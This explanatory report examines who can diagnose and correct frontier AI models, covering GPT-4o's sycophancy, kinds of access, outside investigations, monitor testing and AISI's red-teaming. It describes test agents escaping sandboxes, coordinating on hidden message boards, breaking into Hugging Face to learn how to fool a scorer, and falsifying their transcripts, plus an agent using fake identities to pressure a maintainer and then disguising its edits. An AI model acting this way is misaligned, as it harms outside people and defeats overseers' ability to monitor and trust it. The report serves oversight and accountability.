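# Who can correct a frontier AI model in practice

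## What it takes to correct a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When one behaves badly, correcting it means finding the fault, tracing its cause, changing the model or the system around it, and checking the result. Most frontier models are closed: the developer keeps the model on its own servers, and everyone else reaches it through a service. Users, researchers and governments can all run into faults in a closed model, but how much of the repair they could do themselves depends on what the developer gives them access to.

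### One fault, four steps

Suppose a chatbot begins to flatter its users, calling a weak business plan brilliant and agreeing with people who are plainly wrong. Researchers call this sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an April 2025 update caused this behavior in GPT‑4o, the model then behind ChatGPT.

Someone has to establish what happened. A single fawning reply proves little, since the plan it praised may have been good, and one person's transcript is a tiny sample from a service that 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Anyone trying to correct the model needs many conversations or a test that isolates the flattery. They could show the chatbot the same essay twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and compare the verdicts. Running the test on last month's version as well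 would show whether the fault is new, but most users have neither that version nor records of how it answered.

The next step is to find the cause, and the chatbot's replies help much less with this. The developer may have changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the service places ahead of every conversation. A memory feature may be feeding the user's earlier opinions back to the model. Or the training may have rewarded agreeable answers. Any of these could produce much the same flattering sentences. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined, each of which had looked like an improvement on its own. The direct way to test such a guess is to retrain the model without one of the changes and see whether the flattery goes away.

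The choice of correction depends partly on the time available. Rewriting the system prompt takes hours, restoring an earlier version of the model may take a day, and retraining takes longer. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) argues that the time pressure on a deployed system rules out retraining the full model. A developer may therefore make a change long before it knows what caused the problem.

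Checking the result means rerunning the original test and running others, because the model may have become needlessly critical or got worse at something unrelated. It may also have learned to pass the original test while still flattering people as much as ever elsewhere, so a careful checker keeps some test questions out of the training.

### How a developer makes a model, and what a corrector would want from each stage

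The developer first collects and filters an immense number of examples from across the internet. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of learning, the model works through these examples. Whenever the model makes a mistake, an algorithm slightly adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

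Repeating all that to correct flattery would make little sense. A corrector would still want the weights, as well as the training data to search for material that might have taught the behaviour. Checkpoints, the copies of the weights that a developer saves during training, would help show when the behaviour appeared.

Post-training teaches the pretrained model to behave like an assistant. Developers usually first train it to imitate example answers, then use reinforcement learning. As OpenAI describes reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, the answers are rated using a set of reward signals, and an update makes the higher-rated answers more likely. The signals can come from a reward model (a second model that scores answers), users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, or a training environment (a simulated task with a scoring rule). For example, a programming exercise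 can count as solved when the code passes its tests.

Developers combine several signals, and the mix matters as much as the signals do. In the simplest case the total reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a weighted sum:

$$R(x,y)=\sum_i w_i\,r_i(x,y)$$

Here $r_i$ is the score from signal $i$, and $w_i$ is the importance the developer gives it, which is unrelated to the model's own weights. An example with invented numbers shows how changing $w_i$ can favor flattery. A candid answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If quality counts for 80% of the total, the candid answer wins by 0.80 to 0.74. If the developer changes the split to 60–40, the flattering answer wins by 0.78 to 0.70, even though both scorers still work as before.

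Someone who can only read the replies will notice the flattery but can't see the new split. Someone correcting the model would want the reward models, their relative importance and the environments. The whole training recipe would be better still, meaning the data, order of stages, settings and know-how that produce this particular model.

Safeguards limit what the deployed model does. Some are built into the weights by post-training, which teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. Others are separate filters and monitors that block a message or raise an alarm. All of them make diagnosis harder, because testers cannot tell from a refusal whether the model could have done what was asked. Testers therefore ask for a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions but not to refuse, and for the ability to switch the filters off.

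Deployment adds more parts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. OpenAI also released five major updates to GPT‑4o in ChatGPT within a year of the model's launch, so two people complaining about "GPT‑4o" a few months apart may have used different models. Someone trying to correct the deployed system would want logs of what it did and control over its model version, system prompt and filters.

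### The toolkit

Collected in one place, the tools look like this.

| Tool | What it is | What it does for a corrector |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Records of conversations, actions and system events | Show how often the fault occurs, and since when |
| Evaluation suites | Sets of test prompts or tasks with a scoring method | Measure the fault before and after a change |
| Versions without safeguards | Helpful-only models, and access with the filters off | Separate what the model can do from what its safeguards let through |
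| Weights and internal activity | The model itself, and the values that pass through it as it answers | Allow a search for causes inside the model, and changes to a copy |
| Training data and environments | The material and the simulated tasks the model learned from | Reveal what might have taught the behaviour; supply the means to teach another |
| Reward models | The scorers that steer post-training | Show which answers the training favoured |
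| Checkpoints | Saved copies of the weights | Date the fault, and give a version to return to |
| Training recipe | Data, order of stages, settings and know-how | Makes it possible to repeat the training with one thing changed |
| Training compute | Chips, and time on them | Pays for the repeat |
| Control of the deployed service | The power to set versions, prompts and filters | Brings the correction to users |

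Auditors ask for much of this too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists more than thirty kinds of access that a company might grant, from output probabilities to board minutes and casual conversations with staff. A corrector also needs what is in the last rows of the table. The auditors' list includes records of how a company used its compute, but it omits control of the live service and enough compute to redo the training. That is reasonable, because an auditor's job is to reach a finding, not to change the model.

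The tools also differ in how easily one party can hand them to another. Weights are very large files. A recipe depends partly on what a team of engineers has learned by trial and error, which documents may capture badly.

### Kinds of access

Most discussions of outside scrutiny classify access by how much of a model's workings someone can see. Brundage and colleagues define four kinds, including black-box, grey-box and white-box access. Black-box access lets someone send inputs to a system and analyse its outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the system's operation, such as the chain of thought (the written reasoning a model produces before its answer), the probabilities behind its choice of words, or some of its internal activity. White-box access adds the weights, the architecture and all the internal activity. Most interpretability work needs white-box access because it uses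 the internal activity to work out what a model represents and why it acts as it does.

"Outside-the-box" access, as the same paper calls it, is separate from that ladder. It covers training data and training details, source code, documentation, logs, helpful-only models, custom fine-tuning (training a model further), and the organisation's own records. This category is too broad for the purpose of correction, because it includes both evaluators who can only read training documents and those who can retrain a copy of the model, and only the latter can test a suspected cause by removing it. Documents and data for reading are better kept separate from training access, which means being able to inspect or run the training process itself, with its data, environments, reward models, checkpoints and compute.

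The boundaries between black-box, grey-box and white-box access are not settled. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) counts access to the chain of thought, checkpoints and helpful-only models as black-box, presumably because the evaluator still only sends prompts and reads text. It classes fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box, or as white-box if the evaluator may also rewrite the loss function, the formula that defines what counts as an error in training. The glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* puts training data under white-box access, but the paper's own table of access levels does not. Readers therefore learn little from a press release announcing that an evaluator had "grey-box access" unless they know what that access included.

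Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) take a more useful approach in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*. They ask which part of a model someone can reach, what that person may do with it (sample, inspect, fine-tune, modify), and who the person is. Charnock and colleagues add the information that comes with the model and the time allowed for the work. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, treat data and compute as separate needs.

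None of these schemes includes control of the deployed service as a kind of access. An outsider with full white-box access to a copy of the model could completely remove its tendency to flatter, but users would still be talking to the original.

### Who the actors are

- Developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the models and hold the toolkit for their own.
- Government institutes are state bodies that test models. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), and its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
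- Independent evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, test models from outside government; an embedded evaluator does this from inside a developer, with access close to an employee's.
- Regulators apply the law to developers, and can demand information or changes where the law gives them that power.
- Holders of open weights have downloaded a model whose developer published the weights, as DeepSeek does, and can run and retrain their own copy.

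Vadlamani and colleagues describe the access that different groups typically have, from white-box access for a company's internal teams to black-box access for outside researchers and users.

### Observing, ordering and carrying out

People who say that a government or an evaluator "can" correct a model may mean that it can observe the fault, order a correction, or carry one out. These abilities have different requirements, and having one is weak evidence of having another.

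Observing a model's faults can take little effort. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) the day before the rollback that the flattery went against the company's Model Spec, its published account of how its models should behave. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator looked for the cause. He claimed to have tricked the model into revealing its system prompt, compared it with the prompt after the rollback, and picked out changes that could have caused the flattery. This was a sensible approach for someone with black-box access. But OpenAI later said the cause was probably in the reward signals, which he could not see, and neither he nor Adler could have repaired the model.

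Ordering a correction takes authority, which a regulator may have under the law and a company's management has over its own staff. The hard part is wording the order. "Stop the chatbot flattering people" leaves the developer to choose the test for whether it has stopped. "Take user ratings out of the reward" is much more precise, but whoever writes it has to know that the ratings caused the flattery, which is hard to learn without training access or the developer's word. An authority without the tools to observe or trace a fault can still give orders, but it has to rely heavily on what the developer tells it.

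Correcting a frontier model requires access to its weights or control of the service that runs it. Any correction beyond changing the prompt or rolling back to an earlier version also requires the training recipe and computing power. The developer of a closed model normally has all of these, so even a regulator with every legal power would depend on the developer's engineers to make the correction.

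Anyone who holds a model's open weights can retrain their copy immediately, without permission, and the new version may be much better. But the developer's own service will keep flattering users. So will every other downloaded copy, because, as Kembery and colleagues note, nobody can retract a model once it has spread.

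## Finding out what the model did

GPT‑4o's flattery was easy to notice because users saw it. Developers also run models as agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools while nobody reads along. Some of those agents are models that no customer has used. If one of them does something it shouldn't, most of the evidence is in the developer's own records.

### The records a developer keeps

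The fullest record is a transcript, which covers one agent's run from start to finish. It includes the agent's chain of thought and its tool calls, which are the commands it sent to other software and the results it got back. An investigator wants both because the tool calls may show that the agent opened a file it shouldn't have, and the chain of thought may show whether it knew that.

Infrastructure logs come from the machines around the model. They record network connections, logins, the use of passwords and keys, and changes to shared files. They contain none of the model's reasoning, but they can include actions missing from a transcript.

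A model's activity produces far more records than people can read, so developers run automated monitors over them. A monitor may be an ordinary security tool that looks for odd network traffic, or a second model that reads an agent's reasoning and flags anything suspicious for staff. Monitors only help where the developer has switched them on. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face came from a research run. In its technical report on the break-in, OpenAI writes that its monitoring of chains of thought had concentrated on coding agents used inside the company, and less on research runs.

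Outsiders see almost none of these records. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that most third-party evaluators have tested models through an API, the interface programs use to send prompts to a model. This gives them a record of their own tests but not of what the model did for anyone else. The paper also gives several reasons why developers are reluctant to give evaluators more access. Evaluators on site are likely to come across trade secrets, sometimes by accident. They may also find improprieties that damage the company's reputation or expose it to legal claims, and answering their questions takes up staff time.

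Outsiders therefore learn about misbehaving agents largely from information that developers volunteer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied internal models and non-public information for the report, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

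### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. One was GPT‑5.6 Sol, which the public can now use, and the other was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to work in sandboxes, closed environments that cut them off from the internet and from each other. Many of the exercises turned out to be impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents looked for other ways to pass.

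OpenAI's report shows that the trouble had started two months earlier. On May 12, an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in their shared software repository, and others soon used the repository as a message board. By May 26, agents had also used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both uses at around that time.

On June 27 a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were exchanging messages, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The repository failed late on July 4, and the next day responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it and closed the routes they knew of. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet see how significant the messages were. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7.

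By July 8 agents were back on the internet and had set up a new message board. Between July 11 and July 13 they broke into parts of the production systems that run Hugging Face's live service. Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13.

The public learned of the attack from its victim, Hugging Face. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, says that a language model sifting the company's security data helped spot the intrusion. Staff then used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days. They had first tried commercial models, but safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands, so they ran GLM‑5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines.

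Hugging Face, the victim, could tell from its own logs that an autonomous system had carried out the attack, which credentials it had taken and how it had moved between machines. But it did not know which model was responsible. It suggested either a hosted model that someone had tricked into ignoring its safeguards or an open-weight model without any. Neither guess covered the possibility that a model had escaped from its developer's own test.

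OpenAI didn't know either. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's research systems, and responders linked it to ExploitGym. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. It had also found the address of OpenAI's repository and the same storage account in its own investigation. OpenAI disclosed its responsibility on July 21.

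Hugging Face therefore had a clue that pointed to OpenAI. But an address in a log shows only that traffic passed through a machine, and a human intruder who had taken over OpenAI's server could have left the same trace. Establishing that OpenAI's agents had given the commands required looking at what those agents had been doing, which only OpenAI could do.

OpenAI found out about the breach about a week after it happened, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI now says that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. No outsider has published a test of that claim. The company has extended these monitors to training and evaluation runs of its frontier models. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and it expects them to pause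 a run if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. The June alert is a reason for caution, because the monitoring worked and people looked at the result, but they let the run continue. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

The delay was longer in an Australian case. In June 2026 OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government in September. Better monitoring might have led to an earlier discovery, but it would not have shortened the wait between discovery and notification.

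### Six days at OpenAI

On July 29 OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate how its agents had behaved. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, who was contracting with METR for the work. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt 2026) came out on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's report. The investigators took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 worth of free API credits to analyse the data with GPT‑5.6 Sol.

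The agreement set seven questions. OpenAI and the investigators wanted to know:

1. which models took part, and whether OpenAI used them for anything besides testing;
2. what instructions the agents had;
3. what they did, and in what order;
4. how they reasoned, and how that changed;
5. whether they took steps to conceal their actions;
6. whether separate copies of the models worked together;
7. whether the design of ExploitGym contributed to the behaviour.

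OpenAI had asked for the last one. Everything else was out of scope, including how training had produced the behaviour and how to address it, whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards and investigation had worked, and how good its planned remedies were. OpenAI also chose the dates, June 26 to July 13. Those dates left out the first message boards in May and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems, which went on after July 13.

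The three investigators could question staff, and spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't run the research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. There were good safety reasons for locking the model away, but it meant the investigators could only read about what the agents had done. They couldn't rerun the same situation to see how often the model would do the same thing, or whether a clearer instruction would have stopped it.

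According to The Decoder, METR said before the investigation began that a thorough inquiry would require complete transcripts, interviews with staff, the ability to run all the models involved, and searches through the training data for similar behaviour. OpenAI provided the interviews and, eventually, nearly complete transcripts, but not the research model or the training data.

### What the second and third visits changed

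The original plan was for a single visit of two days. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts and part of the message board. They asked for more, and OpenAI supplied about 200 further transcripts and the main board's full contents, which came to roughly 1.2 million entries. Those arrived late on the final day. (The number is less daunting than it looks, since the agents had chopped files into hundreds or thousands of pieces. Wijk and colleagues identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages.)

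OpenAI invited them back twice, after drafts in which they had spelled out how incomplete their data was.

| Visit | Transcripts | What the investigators could establish |
|---|---|---|
| July 30–31 | About 80, later about 285 | Not enough for confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | Approximate times for the agents' actions, and how agents reasoned about ethical limits; how well they had coordinated remained unclear |
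| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | Who wrote which messages, how the large joint projects developed, and that agents had falsified some records |

OpenAI had picked the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. That sample included plenty of attackers but gave little evidence of how the other agents behaved, and the investigators couldn't tell how much of the attack was missing. To check, they drew 100 messages at random from the board, of which 15 concerned the Hugging Face attack. A complete set of transcripts would have included the author of each of those 15 messages, but the investigators could match only three to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the set held around 30% of the relevant activity.

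For the third visit, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, this time chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators drew another 100 messages and matched 99 of them to an agent. For 93 of those, they found the action that had produced the message. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, although with one miss in a sample of 100, the true share of unmatched messages could be as high as about 5%. OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the investigators would not have noticed anything missing from both.

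The fuller data changed the investigators' account of events as well as their figures. It showed that "PHASEONE", a label in the agents' messages, was the name of an agent. On earlier visits the investigators had taken it for a stage in a group project. A successor with nearly the same name had organised much of the joint work. The investigators also learned that agents had tampered with their own transcripts. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained false tool results, which all appeared to be small tests. An earlier search for deception had missed all of this tampering.

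Wijk and colleagues eventually reported that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI's report says the agents were trying to find or steal solutions to the exercises. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents had already worked out how to produce a correct answer to any exercise, but believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got it. In their account, most of them attacked Hugging Face to find out how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

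The agents' motive matters for anyone who has to correct the model. A developer can respond to agents stealing answers by guarding the answers better, but if agents are trying to deceive whatever checks their work, every other test that uses an automated scorer is suspect too. It is well documented that agents had a method for producing answers. How many had each motive is less certain, because that estimate rests on an AI model's labels for 100 agents. The labeling model classed about 60% as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% as mainly after solutions or other agents' work. The investigators warn that the two motives were often hard to tell apart, and they had no time to check the labels carefully.

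### Letting an AI do the reading

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), too much for three people to read in six days. The three delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT‑5.6 Sol, which often managed further agents. OpenAI helped by raising the limit on their use of the model from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

The AI readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the investigators could check thoroughly. One reader left a large amount of data out of an early figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. For example, one agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent-looking description,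 and the reader's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

GPT‑5.6 Sol was also an awkward choice of reader because about 5% of the agents in the incident were copies of it. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the readers had lied to protect the agents, but were not confident they would have noticed if the readers had. They think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. They also say that without AI help, they could not have done an investigation like this in the time they had.

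The investigators tested their reconstructed times against known ones and found a median error of about 12 seconds. OpenAI supplied exact times for 20 actions as a further check. The investigators ran similar tests on their counts of who posted what. Findings that something rarely happened are less reliable, because a reader that overlooked cases would produce the same result. One such finding is that no agent tried to alert a human, though the search found between three and six that had briefly considered it.

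### What OpenAI could remove

The investigators were free to describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. For example, the investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed 30 of them in the published version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. According to a statement at the top of the published report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it.

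That statement protects readers, who would otherwise have no way to tell a minor cut from a major one. Wijk and colleagues also write that they were conscious that a report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but a tougher report could have meant they were not invited back.

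Some basic facts stayed private despite the two reports. Forlini noticed that OpenAI had not published the exact prompt it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues describe the instructions only in general terms. The agents were to use one specified weakness in the target software and would fail if they used another route.

### Testing the monitors

An investigation after the fact depends on someone raising the alarm, so METR and Redwood have also examined whether developers' monitoring would raise it. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks on site testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. The employee found several previously unknown weaknesses, according to Charnock and colleagues.

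METR and Redwood ran a similar pilot at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, separately from the Hugging Face investigation. Each sent one researcher. CNA reports that the two could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but were escorted on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. They too found several new weaknesses, in the monitoring system as it stood on or before July 21, and OpenAI has said it fixed those affecting its production safeguards. The publication terms were stricter than for the incident report. OpenAI received 61 pages, the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

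The two pilots were small, and each looked at one company's system at one moment, so they can't show how good monitoring is across the industry. But one or two outsiders found gaps within three weeks at each of two leading developers, so a developer should not be very reassured by having seen no warning signs.

### Who can do this today

A developer can investigate its own model with far more evidence than anyone else. OpenAI has gone back over millions of training and evaluation runs since July, while the outside team had about 1,300 transcripts. But a developer may have no reason to look, as OpenAI had none during the week its agents were attacking Hugging Face. With an open-weight model, whoever runs the copy has the logs, and the original developer may have no evidence at all.

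Victims can reconstruct what happened on their own systems if they keep good logs, but identifying the model behind an attack is much harder for them.

Independent evaluators have shown that they can reconstruct a very complicated incident in six days and correct a developer's account of it. They needed the developer to invite them, collect the data and explain how it had put the data together. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised evaluators more regular access.

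A government institute with capable technical staff could probably do the same work, since most of it is analysing records and questioning the people who made them. The institute would need the same records, and it would first have to hear that something had happened. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the July attack before OpenAI knew of its own part in it. The agents also broke into OpenAI's research systems that month, but OpenAI was the only victim of that break-in with anything to disclose.

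## Testing a closed model from outside the company

Evaluators who test a model themselves create their own records, while investigators who arrive after an incident depend on the developer's. Evaluators choose the tasks, run the model on them and keep a transcript of every run, so if the model does something it shouldn't, they can see what it did and count how often it happened. But the developer still decides whether they get access to the model, and in what form.

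### What the two sides have to settle

Outside tests of closed models depend on voluntary agreements in Britain and the United States, but the EU's AI Office can legally require access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes developers setting the terms of access case by case. RUSI researchers Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert found that access varies enormously between countries, companies and individual agreements, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*.

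It matters which version of a model is tested, because developers keep changing a model until they release it, and often afterwards. Later training may introduce faults that an early version lacked, or remove ones it had. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that, according to OpenAI, the UK institute AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT‑6.2 Astra, and the released model came with stricter safeguards against risky hacking help.

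Evaluators usually want the safeguards off, but they need them on to find out how hard the safeguards are to break.

Letting outside testers read a closed model's chain of thought is a separate concession by the company. When AISI investigated Anthropic's Mythos 5, it read the model's raw chain of thought, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). Without that access, AISI would still have known that the model attacked people, but not that the model had first reasoned that those people were simulated.

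Time and compute limit what an evaluator can find. An agent may work on one task for days, and AISI found in 2026 that raising the cap on an agent's computing budget changes how capable it appears. An evaluator with a tight deadline could honestly report that a model can't do something it would have done with another day.

AISI publishes results about named models on its own blog, but some findings reach the public without the model's name. When AISI staff tricked a chatbot into giving a recipe for anthrax in front of a New York Times reporter, the newspaper agreed not to name the chatbot.

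### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which then prime minister Rishi Sunak announced in November 2023, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It relies on companies agreeing to hand over their models for testing and, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* points out, it does not approve or ban them. The British government has memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that include commitments to work with AISI. The institute also has a research partnership with Google DeepMind that covers shared access to data, and it has collaborated with Microsoft on testing high-risk capabilities since May 2026.

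AISI says it has over 100 technical staff, including senior people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The government has backed it with £360 million (about $480 million), according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article syndicated in The Indian Express. AISI also says it has substantial computing resources but doesn't give a figure.

Developers have given the institute models that few other outsiders could use. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from the public because of the model's hacking ability. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. It can also switch off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking requests.

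### Breaking safeguards so that the developer can fix them

Xander Davies leads AISI's red team, which attacks models' safeguards to find weaknesses. When a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the team may use an algorithm that sends it thousands of variations of the request until one works. In spring 2026 the team got through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and obtained hacking tips.

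The red team gives its results to the developer. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," Davies told The New York Times, adding that the companies "actually strengthen their system with us". This is his own account, and he did not say what OpenAI changed. But in October 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI also reported that they had worked with AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, to evaluate and strengthen their safeguards, according to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*.

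Outside testers can help a developer improve its safeguards because a successful attack gives the developer something specific to fix. Its engineers can block the attack, or train the model against it, without knowing exactly why it worked. When a fault comes from the mix of rewards in training, it is much harder for testers to give the developer something specific to fix.

There is some evidence that safeguards have improved. According to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a government press release of December 2025, the time AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general method for getting round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, an improvement of roughly 40-fold. AISI isn't solely responsible for this improvement, since developers also test their own safeguards, and it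 still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. The measure also depends on the attackers' skill. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so its red team may now be able to develop a stronger attack in an hour than it could in 2025.

### Zero Energy

AISI also measures what models can do when unrestricted. To test hacking, it builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for an agent to attack. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a small and weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges and published results for the hardest on December 1 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

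Zero Energy simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, an American security firm, helped build it. The network has separate sections for corporate work, management and research. AISI did not deliberately add a route through its defences. Each agent starts on a machine with network access but no login details. AISI told the agents only their goal, which was to recover a scrambled copy of the password that controls the research section's Windows systems.

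| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT‑6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT‑6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and the run counts from Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth GPT‑6 Astra run. At these median prices, all 23 successful runs would have cost less than $7,000. A test like this is cheap to run once it exists, but few people can build a realistic network and keep building harder ones. AISI had planned to use the range for several months, according to TRT Haber, and its director, Henry de Zoete, said he had expected this series of tests to last much longer.

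The result has several limits. A mistake in the network's router let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to block at the start. The range had automated protection but no security team watching for intruders, and a Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

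Security companies want models that can break into networks, so a developer may not treat this ability as a fault, as it would flattery, and may decide to keep it and control who can use it. Zero Energy measures how much damage the model could do if its safeguards failed, but doesn't show whether the model would attack anyone without being told to. AISI found evidence on that question by accident.

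### When AISI's own test went wrong

On July 28, 2026, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff found that the agent responsible had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run of the evaluation and isolated the machines involved.

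AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on August 4, describes an evaluation that compared two cyber ranges, using seven models and 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. The worst came from an agent running Mythos 5. It researched the maintainers of an open-source project, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve its code. When someone challenged the submission in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI's investigation found no real-world harm.

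AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, so they had not escaped from anything. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. But that can't be the whole explanation, because some agents behaved the same way when they had all the instructions they needed.

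AISI concedes that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to revisit that judgement. Its general security monitoring detected the traffic up to three days after the behaviour began on July 25. OpenAI took longer to notice the Hugging Face attack, but AISI had no monitoring of the evaluation itself. Because AISI had conducted the runs, it had the transcripts of all 122 and could work out what had happened without asking a developer for anything.

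AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. Anthropic had separately found that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests in a third party's environment, and it paused outside cyber testing of its pre-release models for several weeks. By August 31 it had resumed that testing, according to Reuters. AISI had promised to control internet access more tightly, monitor evaluations as they run, and review how it designs its tests. On October 1 it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three changes and could resume most of its evaluations.

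The Zero Energy runs took place without internet access. This protects the public but makes the test less like a real attack, since human hackers can look things up and download tools. The incident also gives developers a reason to be careful about whom they give a model without safeguards, because AISI's test reached strangers on the internet even though AISI has expert staff and the backing of a government department.

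### CAISI and METR

CAISI grew out of the US AI Safety Institute, and RUSI describes its mandate as reoriented around national security. It is much smaller than the UK's AISI and will receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The New York Times. AISI's £360 million may cover a longer period, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but a longer period wouldn't account for most of the gap.

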